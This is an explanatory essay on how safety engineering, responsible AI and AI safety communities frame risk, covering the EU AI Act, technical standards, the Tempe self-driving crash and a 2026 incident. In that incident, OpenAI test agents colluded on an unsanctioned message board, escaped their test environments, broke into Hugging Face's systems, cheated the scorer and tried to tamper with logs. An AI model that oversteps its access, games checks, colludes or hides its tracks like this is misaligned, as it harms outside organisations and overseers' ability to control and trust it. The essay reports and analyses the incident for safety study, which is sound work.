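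The most direct attempt to unite AI safety and AI ethics is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), whose annual conference brings together researchers from universities, companies, charities and governments. Roytburg and Miller welcomed the association but noticed that even its call for papers put safety and ethics topics in separate tracks. They recommended joint sessions, reviewers from both fields, and doctoral workshops where technical researchers and social scientists have to write together.

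Some of the people Bo and colleagues interviewed appreciated such a conference. But one thought it still leaned towards AI safety because "the safety groups have money and presence". Another said that the opportunities to connect were superficial and "didn't quite work this year". These are two people's impressions, and nobody can expect a new conference to change researchers' collaborations within a year or two.

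Aiming for a single community may also be a mistake. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that a forced merger could weaken lines of research that do better apart, and recommend starting with problems both fields already have. Roytburg and Miller suggest doing this by sharing methods. AI safety researchers have developed tools for tracing how a model reaches an answer, and auditors could use them to find out why a hiring program rejects more women. Auditors and their colleagues know how to consult the people a system affects, which could help AI safety researchers decide whose values a model should follow.

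## Whose vocabulary do laws and standards use?

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, draws on several of these communities. Its rules on AI inside products come from product safety law, which safety engineers have worked with for decades. Its duties to protect fundamental rights cover the same concerns as responsible AI, and its rules for the most capable general-purpose models grew out of debates in AI safety.

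Sometimes a single definition mixes these traditions. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which lists the Act's definitions, defines risk as engineers do, by combining "the probability of an occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". But under its definition of a "serious incident", the incident can be an injury or a breach of a law that protects fundamental rights. A robot arm that crushes a worker's hand could count as one, and so could a recruitment program that unlawfully rejects older applicants.

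In 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed some of it, because the technical standards and national authorities that companies needed were not ready. The amending law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus. It entered into force on 27 July, three days after its publication, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2026). The main duties now apply from these dates:

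| Phrase in the Act | Who has the duty | Main evidence | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Safety component" | Companies that sell AI as part of certain regulated products | Technical documentation, risk management records and test results | 2 August 2028 |
| "Fundamental rights" | Public bodies and some companies that use high-risk AI | An assessment of whom the system could harm and how they could complain | 2 December 2027 |
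| "Systemic risk" | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Model evaluations, attacks on the model by testers, incident reports | 2 August 2025 |

Most of the Act's other rules have applied since 2 August 2026. A ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent will follow on 2 December 2026. It covers systems built for this purpose and systems that foreseeably produce such images because their providers have not taken adequate precautions. Lawmakers wanted to protect people's dignity, but they judge the precautions by "reasonably foreseeable misuse", a phrase familiar from product safety. The precautions they suggest include training models to refuse requests and filtering the models' output, both of which AI safety researchers also study.

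### When is AI a safety component?

European manufacturers of lifts, toys and medical devices have to show that a product meets legal requirements before they sell it. For riskier products, an outside inspector called a notified body usually checks the evidence. This procedure is called a conformity assessment. The AI Act adds requirements to it on subjects such as data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. These requirements apply if the product needs an outside assessment and the AI is either the product itself or a safety component of it.

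A safety component is one that fulfils a safety function, or one "the failure or malfunctioning of which endangers" people's health and safety, or property. Lawmakers worried that companies could not tell which components this covered. Under the Omnibus, a component has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce such dangers. Software used only for convenience or efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger somebody.

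Suppose an AI program dims a syringe pump's screen at night so that patients can sleep. Its purpose is convenience, but it would still be a safety component if a fault could turn the screen black while morphine is flowing. The manufacturer can discover this only by asking how the program might fail, as engineers do in a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). The American law firm Paul, Weiss likewise warns companies that realistic failure modes, not just a product's stated purpose, can make its AI high-risk.

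Most of the Act's requirements for high-risk AI apply only indirectly to cars, aircraft and, since the Omnibus, machinery. The Commission has to take those requirements into account when it writes the rules for each industry. The law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XIII* page includes the article that requires this for motorcycles, and similar articles cover cars. For machinery, the Commission must add requirements on high-risk AI that apply by 2 August 2028.

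### Fundamental rights

AI can also be high-risk because of what people use it for. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring and sorting emergency patients by urgency. Public bodies and companies that provide public services must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using most of the systems on the list. Companies that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price their life or health insurance must do the same.

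A council, for instance, would describe how it plans to use a system, which residents the system could harm, who will supervise it and how residents can complain. A responsible AI team would recognise most of these questions. The Omnibus lets organisations avoid duplicate work by referring to parts of any data protection assessment they have already written. The Commission's AI Office will also provide a questionnaire, which could encourage standard answers.

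Fairness and privacy conflict here too. A company cannot tell whether its recruitment program disadvantages an ethnic group unless it knows which applicants belong to that group. The European Union now allows companies to use such sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

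Dobbe notes a widespread concern that a risk-based approach protects human rights too little. An engineer may accept a small chance of a broken finger, but many lawyers would not call a small chance of racial discrimination acceptable. Defenders of the Act can reply that it adds to existing laws on discrimination and privacy, so a company that passes the Act's conformity assessment can still lose a discrimination case.

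### Systemic risk

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must also have a significant effect on the EU market because of the models' reach or their effects on matters such as public health, security or fundamental rights. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models.

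This makes the definition relative, so a model could fall outside it because competitors have overtaken it, even though the model itself is no safer than before. One argument for a relative definition is that an old model may add little danger if anyone can use a better one, but this depends on whether the better model is equally easy to misuse. A criminal might prefer an older model without safeguards to a newer one with them.

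The Act also presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The experts who drafted the EU's detailed guidance on systemic risk assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they warned that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold and also consider measures of capability.

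Even within AI safety, "systemic risk" has more than one meaning. The International AI Safety Report of 2025 used the term for wider effects on society, such as job losses and companies' dependence on a few models, and put weapons and loss of control under other headings. In the EU's guidance, weapons and loss of control are leading examples of systemic risk.

### Hazard analysis or capability tests?

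This guidance is part of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can sign the Code voluntarily as a way of meeting their duties under the Act. CSET thinks the Code's safety and security chapter goes far beyond what companies were doing at the time.

A company that signs the chapter starts by identifying the systemic risks from its model and writing scenarios for how each could lead to harm. It then analyses the risks, decides whether they are acceptable and, if they are not, adds safeguards and begins again. It must do all this at least before releasing the model. During development it also runs quicker tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as after using a certain amount of computing power.

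Every company that signs the Code must consider four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights. For each risk, the Future of Life Institute copy of the Code lists several kinds of analysis, including gathering information that does not depend on the model, testing the model, modelling how the harm could happen and estimating the risk.

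Under the Code, companies must therefore do both capability tests and something close to hazard analysis. Writing scenarios and modelling how they could happen resembles a safety engineer's work, but the Code does not require a method such as STPA or a fault tree. Its rules for testing models are much more detailed. Companies must also define risk tiers by a model's capabilities, much like the thresholds in their own policies, and explain which safeguards each tier would require.

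The Code requires attention to a model's propensities (what it tends to do) and affordances (such as the tools it can use), as well as its capabilities. A model capable of deleting a company's files is less dangerous if it seldom tries to and has no access to them.

Signatories to the Code promise to keep systemic risks "acceptable", an engineering term, but each company sets and justifies its own criteria. This leaves the Code open to Khlaaf and Myers West's objection that developers are deciding how much danger the public should accept. The AI Office can examine a company's reasons, but the Code gives it no numerical benchmark, such as a maximum yearly probability of disaster.

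Dobbe hoped that the Code would make up for the technical focus of product standards by including lessons from system safety. The final version includes some of these lessons. It applies throughout a model's life, and companies must say who is responsible for each risk and promote a healthy "risk culture". But it covers models rather than the systems that other companies build with them. Developers need to consider those systems only as far as they can reasonably foresee them, so they don't have to know, for example, how a particular hospital arranges its night shifts.

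METR (2025), an American organisation that evaluates AI models, has written an example of the framework that signatories must produce. It includes practices that engineers would recognise, such as safety margins, open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour and a procedure for serious incidents, although the dangers may be new to them.

### What "safe" means in technical standards

Laws usually leave the details to standards, which committees of experts write. The four standards below are among the main ones that deal with AI.

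| Standard | Who wrote it | What "safe" or "risk" means | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | The ISO committee behind the main car safety standards | Safe means free from unreasonable risk | Published in December 2024 as a specification, a provisional kind of standard |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | ISO and IEC's joint AI committee, with functional safety experts | Safe means free from unacceptable risk | Published in January 2024 as a report; its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still a draft in 2025 |
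| UL 4600 | Engineers and other members of an American standards panel | Safe means that a safety case shows the risk is acceptable | First published in 2020; third edition in 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC's joint AI committee | Risk means the "effect of uncertainty", good or bad | Published in December 2023; organisations can obtain certificates |

ISO/PAS 8800 applies older car standards to AI and focuses on dangerous behaviour of the whole vehicle. If a camera's neural network mistakes a plastic bag for a rock, engineers have to ask whether the car might brake hard in front of a lorry. They then build an argument, supported by evidence, that such errors leave no unreasonable risk.

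UL 4600 is a standard for vehicles and other products that work without a human operator. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, led the writing of its first version. A company that follows UL 4600 has to produce a safety case and have an independent assessor check it. The standard contains long lists of things the company might overlook, but it sets no pass mark, such as a maximum number of crashes per million miles.

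ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control systems working correctly, and sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assess Class I technology with existing functional safety standards. For example, they could read every branch of a small decision tree that stops a factory press. Class II technology does not fully fit those standards, but engineers can use other methods where the standards fall short. For Class III, they know of no adequate methods. A frontier language model with sole control of the press might well belong in Class III, although the same model could be acceptable if a simple, well-tested device could always stop the press.

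ISO/IEC 42001 is closer to responsible AI. It describes how an organisation should manage AI, including how to assign responsibilities and assess effects on individuals and society. Its definition of risk comes from general management standards and includes unexpected benefits as well as harms. A certificate shows that an organisation's management system meets the standard, but a customer could make a serious mistake by taking it as proof that the organisation's products are safe.

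Companies cannot assume that following these standards satisfies the AI Act either. Only harmonised standards, which the EU has formally recognised, create a legal presumption that a product complies. The delay in writing harmonised standards was one reason for the Omnibus.

Dobbe also objects to how committees write European standards on AI. He cites research by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which found that technology companies had far more influence in these committees than civil society did. Companies can reply that a usable standard needs people who know how the products work. That is a good reason to include them when the subject is sensor errors, but a less convincing one when the subject is preventing discrimination.

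### Why two governments dropped the word "safety"

Britain and the United States each founded an AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it in 2025. In February, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that his country's institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

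In June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used censorship and regulations "under the guise of national security". The centre would instead help American companies innovate and would evaluate "demonstrable risks", including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

The two governments therefore kept much of the same work but explained the change differently. Britain presented its institute's new name as a more precise description of the work, while the American government presented its new name as a move away from regulation. Lin and colleagues use "security" for protection against deliberate attacks. By that definition the British name is not very precise, because the institute still studies models that might escape human control and in July 2025 announced a £15 million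 fund for alignment research.

### One model, several sets of documents

These differences matter to anyone who builds a product with a general-purpose model. Suppose a company adapts one into an assistant that sorts emergency patients by urgency, and a public hospital in the EU buys it. The assistant is a medical device that needs an outside assessment, and emergency triage is also on the Act's list of high-risk uses. By the time all the duties apply, several organisations will have to produce documents:

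1. **The model's developer** describes the model for companies that build on it. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists this among the developer's duties, with an exception for free, open-source models. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer also reports its risk assessment to the AI Office.
2. **The company and its model supplier** sign an agreement on the information and technical access that the company needs.
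3. **The company** prepares a technical file for the notified body. It includes a list of hazards and how the company controls them, clinical evidence, information about the training data and instructions for human oversight. The company also documents its quality management system.
4. **The hospital** writes a fundamental rights impact assessment and, because it uses health data, a data protection assessment.
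5. **The company and the hospital** keep records once the assistant is in use and report serious incidents.

The Act lets the company include AI risks in the risk management it already does for medical devices, and the Commission must publish guidance on this by 1 August 2027.

The agreement with the supplier matters because the company cannot analyse failures it does not know about. The Omnibus also covers companies that turn somebody else's AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider must then tell them about "known limitations and failure modes", unless it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system in this way. A provider could avoid this duty with one sentence in its terms of use, leaving the company that changed the system to find the failures itself.

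A carmaker that turns the same model into a voice assistant needs a different set of documents. If the assistant can change the car's speed, engineers need a hazard analysis under ISO 26262 for faults, and another under ISO 21448 for cases such as the assistant misunderstanding the driver. They can use ISO/PAS 8800 to argue that the AI's errors leave no unreasonable risk. The authority that approves new cars will also want evidence about cybersecurity. If the car drives itself, the carmaker may also choose to write a safety case under UL 4600. The carmaker does not need a fundamental rights impact assessment, because voice control of a car is not on the Act's list.

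The regulators also differ. McDermid and colleagues point out that an authority responsible for one industry, such as shipping, has neither the power nor the staff to examine risks outside it. They suggest that national AI regulators study the general dangers of models and share what they learn with these authorities. For example, a national regulator could examine what would happen if the booking systems for trains, ferries and aircraft failed together because they used the same model.

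Information could easily get lost between these documents. Suppose tests show that the hospital's assistant gives women with heart attacks too low a priority. The company would record this in its technical file as a hazard with a likelihood and a severity, while the hospital would record it in its assessment as possible discrimination. The developer's report on systemic risk may not mention it, because the developer was testing for loss of control and help with weapons. The single, modular safety case that the York researchers propose would let the company record the problem once and refer to it wherever it matters, but the company would still have to explain it to each regulator in that regulator's terms.

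## How would each community explain the same accident?

In 2018 a self-driving test car killed a woman in Arizona, and in July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. Investigators have published accounts of both events, so people from different traditions can argue from the same facts. The explanations below that name a source come from published analyses, and the rest illustrate how someone trained in a tradition might reason.

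### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a 49-year-old woman was pushing her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental self-driving software hit her at 63 km/h and killed her. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 107 metres away.

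The software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched several times between labelling her a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Whenever the label changed, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road. It predicted that unknown objects would stay still and that vehicles or bicycles in the next lane would continue along it. Its designers had also not allowed for people crossing the road away from a pedestrian crossing.

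About 1.2 seconds before impact, the software determined that the woman was in the car's path. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before any very hard braking, because a false alarm could otherwise make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the car did not alert her when the wait began. After the wait, the software could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. It sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown with 0.2 seconds left.

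The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, but Uber switched it off during automated driving. Uber's and Volvo's radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving, including most of the last six seconds. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the software. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against their complacency, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It found that the pedestrian's crossing there while impaired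 by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing also contributed.

### What would have prevented it?

The software reported no faults during the trip, and investigators found nothing wrong with the brakes. A safety engineer would therefore look for missing protections, as the NTSB did. Uber had disabled Volvo's emergency braking and, about five months before the crash, removed the second employee who used to ride in each car. That left one operator, who had already completed the route 73 times, and people are very poor at monitoring a machine that rarely fails. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors seldom checked the recordings, so a safety engineer using STPA would find that supervisors received almost no feedback from operators.

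After the crash, Uber turned Volvo's system back on, removed the one-second delay and put a second employee in each car. It also installed cameras that alert an operator who looks away and set up an independent safety department.

An assurance specialist might start with the operational design domain. Uber restricted testing to mapped routes, 45 mph (72 km/h) and reasonable weather. It did not exclude roads where people might cross away from crossings, although its own training prepared operators for such people, with motorised dummies as pedestrians. Nor could Uber have relied on its driving record. Its cars had driven the 11.2-mile test loop about 50,000 times, or 560,000 miles. Even if nobody had died and the software had never changed, the rule of three would rule out only death rates above

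3/560,000 per mile, or about 540 per 100 million miles.

That is nearly 500 times the rate for human drivers in RAND's calculation. The specialist would want Uber to start in much easier conditions and widen the range as evidence accumulated. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it used a one-mile loop and a maximum speed of 25 mph.

A control theorist would ask when the car could last have stopped in time. It was travelling at about 20 m/s, and the software could brake at up to 7 m/s². But it could increase its braking by only 5 m/s² each second, so reaching the maximum took 1.4 seconds. During that time the car would travel

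20 × 1.4 − 5 × 1.4³/6 ≈ 26 metres

and slow to about 15 m/s. It would need another 15²/14 ≈ 16 metres to stop, or 42 metres in all. By the recorded speeds, the car was 42 metres from the woman about 2.2 seconds before the impact. The software recognised the emergency a full second too late to stop.

This calculation is too strict because it treats her as a fixed obstacle. Volvo's system would have started braking only 1.4 seconds before the impact, but in most of the simulations that delayed the car enough for her to walk clear. A better safe set would account for her movement as well as the car's. A control theorist would propose a safety filter that assumes anything on the road might move into the car's path, however the system classifies it. But such a filter might also brake for every cyclist in the next lane, and Uber had introduced the one-second wait to avoid needless braking.

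A responsible AI researcher might ask why people in Tempe were part of an experiment. They were indirect stakeholders, and Arizona did not make Uber apply for permission or explain how it would manage the danger to them. The central reservation beside the crash site had brick paving that looked like a footpath, although signs told people to use a crossing elsewhere. If designers had talked to pedestrians there, they might have learned that people often crossed away from the official crossings. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require applications and have experts evaluate them. A responsible AI researcher would probably also want residents to have a say.

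### Trying the "concrete problems" on real cases

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) used the Tempe crash to examine how the field of AI safety describes accidents. They matched real events to three of the five problems that Amodei and colleagues had illustrated with an office-cleaning robot.

Raji and Dobbe discuss Tempe under safe exploration, the problem of preventing a system from doing harm while it learns. Uber was collecting data on public roads with a car that everyone expected to make mistakes, so they argue that the important failure was in the protections around the car. They also consider the label "absent supervision", from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, because the operator was not watching. They find it inadequate, since Uber already had a way to monitor its operators and rarely used it. The label also fits poorly because the gridworlds paper uses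 it for an agent that behaves differently when nobody is watching, and Uber's software had no information about whether anyone was.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's distraction, and that the contributing factors stemmed from Uber's safety culture. Raji and Dobbe say instead that the NTSB declared safety culture the official cause. The finding supports their argument less than they suggest, though the NTSB did devote much of its analysis to the company.

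Raji and Dobbe's example of negative side effects is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations that led to a lawsuit over the exposure of subscribers' private records. Amodei and colleagues treated side effects mainly as things a designer had failed to anticipate, but a company may know about a harm and accept it because other people bear it. A mathematical penalty for side effects does not help if the designer leaves those people out. Raji and Dobbe also count harms from building a system, such as the poor pay of workers who label disturbing pictures.

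Raji and Dobbe's example of scalable oversight is a cancer-treatment adviser based on IBM's Watson. A Texas hospital spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy laws made patient records unavailable, so the system relied on guidelines and journal articles. In 2018 regulators approved a new drug after results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their guidelines for lung cancer, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. Raji and Dobbe conclude that machine learning may be unsuitable for some uses, a problem that better oversight of the system would not solve.

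A few cases can show that a vocabulary leaves something out, but not how often this matters. Raji and Dobbe also play down the technical side of the Tempe crash. In Uber's own simulation, revised software recognised the woman and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. An AI safety researcher could reasonably say that the old software lacked a way to act on its uncertainty, because a car should slow down when its label for an object keeps changing. Uber might have made that change earlier if it had employed someone to look for such dangers.

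### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their safeguards reduced. The agents were supposed to work separately. According to OpenAI, they communicated through unauthorised channels, gained internet access and accessed other organisations' systems. A research model that only OpenAI's employees could use was mainly responsible. On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. It did not know whose agent it was, and said it had told the police. OpenAI admitted responsibility five days later, The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

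The first explanations were fairly reassuring. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers to help them pass the test. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's account of the attack said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

The August findings were more worrying. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) described how OpenAI's agents coordinated the attack over several days on a shared message board that the company had not sanctioned. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack, which seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the test's scorer worked. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) added that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying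 to make the scorer accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs.

OpenAI had also received warnings. Its technical report describes agents communicating in unexpected ways in May and causing an outage in early July. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) concluded from the report that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them.

The evidence is thinner than for Tempe. The NTSB is independent of the companies it investigates, and its investigation took 20 months. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove information from their report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

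### Five explanations of the break-in

A safety engineer would recognise the missed warnings and a common-cause failure. OpenAI had put the agents in separate test environments, but the environments shared some infrastructure, and the agents exploited flaws in it. The engineer might require a test to stop after any unexplained contact between agents, and give somebody outside the test team the authority to stop it.

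Assurance specialists would want a safety case for the test itself. Its main claim would be that the agents could not affect anyone outside the test. The events of May would have counted as evidence against that claim, and OpenAI would have had to address them before running more tests with reduced safeguards. A control theorist would look for the last moment when shutting down the agents could still have prevented harm, and would want an automatic shutdown before then.

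A responsible AI researcher would object that Hugging Face and its users never agreed to take part. OpenAI alone decided how much risk to create for them. Remedies might include liability for the damage, a duty to warn any organisation a test could affect, and an outside investigator with legal powers.

AI safety researchers would mainly try to explain the agents' behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR, which employs Wijk and Cotra, wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. They would also ask whether the agents deceived people or colluded, whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, and whether OpenAI's planned countermeasures address the cause.

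In the table, the safety engineer's view of the Tempe crash follows the NTSB, and the responsible AI view draws partly on Raji and Dobbe. The AI safety view of the break-in draws on Wijk and colleagues and METR. The other entries are illustrative.

| Tradition | Cause of the Tempe crash | Remedy | Cause of the break-in | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety engineering | Uber removed protections and barely supervised its operators | Restore the protections; manage safety independently | Test environments shared a weakness; staff did not act on warnings | Separate the environments; let someone independent stop tests |
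| Assured autonomy | Uber tested in conditions its evidence did not cover | Start with easier conditions and widen them gradually | Nobody revised the claim of isolation after the events of May | A safety case for each dangerous test |
| Control theory | The software recognised danger too late to stop | A filter that allows for an object's possible movements | The agents passed the point where shutdown would prevent harm | Automatic shutdown before that point |
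| Responsible AI | Uber tested on people who had no say | Permits and public consultation | OpenAI put outsiders at risk without asking them | Liability, warnings and independent investigation |
| AI safety | The software could not act on its own uncertainty | Software that slows down when unsure | Agents pursued a high score by cheating and working together | Change the training; assume that agents may evade safeguards |

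### A faulty part or a strategic agent?

Most of the remedies in the table could work together, but the communities disagree about whether they would keep working. Uber's software did not look for a way around the changes Uber made after the crash, but OpenAI's agents got out through a different flaw from the one behind the outage in early July. If engineers repaired only the flaws that agents had already used, agents might always find another.

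The agents could have deceived their testers without wishing to damage Hugging Face, just as an employee who falsifies an expense claim may wish the company well. The July and August accounts are therefore easier to reconcile than they first appear.

Safety scientists can answer that focusing on an agent's motives distracts from the company that gave it the opportunity. *Unsafe at any AUC* rejects questions about risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, because risk arises from how people, organisations and machines interact. That fits OpenAI's missed warnings. But the agents were part of that interaction too, and an investigator who ignored their planning could not explain why hundreds of them joined the attack.

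*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* distinguishes active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines people's control, from passive loss of control, in which people stop supervising it properly. Tempe resembles the passive kind, and the break-in had elements of both. Neither incident meets the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition, which requires that nobody has a clear path to regaining control.

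### Could anyone have written down the failure beforehand?

The worst outcome was easy to state for both events: the car hits someone, or an agent reaches a computer outside the test. Uber lacked a good prediction of which situations would lead to a collision. Engineers could have improved that prediction by watching how people crossed that road.

OpenAI's prediction problem was harder, because the agents used a flaw that nobody had known about. The company could have assumed the worst, that an agent can get through any software barrier, and run the tests on computers with no outside connection. This would protect outsiders without anyone having to understand the agents. But it might make some tests less realistic, and it doesn't help once a company wants to sell the agent to customers who need it to use the internet.

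A rule about outside computers would also not have covered much of what worried the investigators. The agents cheated and tried to alter logs, which they could have done without leaving the test. OpenAI could have banned each of these actions if somebody had thought of it. But the general rule that agents should do the task as its designers intended doesn't define a set of states that a monitor can measure. Control theorists can therefore help more with containing an agent than with making it honest.

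### Do past accidents tell us about the worst ones?

Before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of these another vehicle had hit the test car. A company that looked only at this record might have worried more about other drivers hitting its cars than about its cars hitting pedestrians. Yet Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, refused to call the Tempe crash an accident, because he thought everything about it was predictable except the time and place.

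*Unsafe at any AUC* makes a similar argument about much larger disasters. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, some people at NASA and its contractors knew that a seal could fail in the cold. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how organisations come to treat such warning signs as normal. On this view, past disasters are good evidence about future ones because organisations keep ignoring warnings in similar ways.

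AI safety researchers doubt that this is enough. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack called it "a major warning shot" that might be the last. A more capable group of agents might hide its activity better, or do something people could not undo. This is a personal judgement that past break-ins, however many, could not confirm or refute.

The break-in gives both sides some support. Warnings came before it, as safety scientists would expect, and agents cheated and colluded, as AI safety researchers had feared. But it is better evidence about how a company responds to warnings than about how badly its models would behave. Because the accident happened only once, further experiments are needed to answer METR's question about whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances.

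### Who counts as harmed?

The NTSB's report lists one death and an uninjured operator. Responsible AI researchers would say the company also harmed the other people who shared Tempe's roads with its test cars, because it exposed them to danger without asking. A safety engineer would call that exposure a risk and record harm only when somebody was hurt.

Nobody was physically injured in the break-in, according to the published accounts. An engineer concerned only with injuries might leave it to the security department, but one who uses Leveson's broader definition could count the damage to property or to Hugging Face's work. A responsible AI researcher would also consider the people who had trusted the site with their models and data.

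The STPA paper cites a view among some AI safety researchers that losing control of an AI system is a psychological harm in itself. More commonly, AI safety researchers treat loss of control as a hazard and worry about the people a later, more capable system could hurt. Those people cannot report an injury or take part in a consultation, so someone else has to decide how much to give up to protect them.
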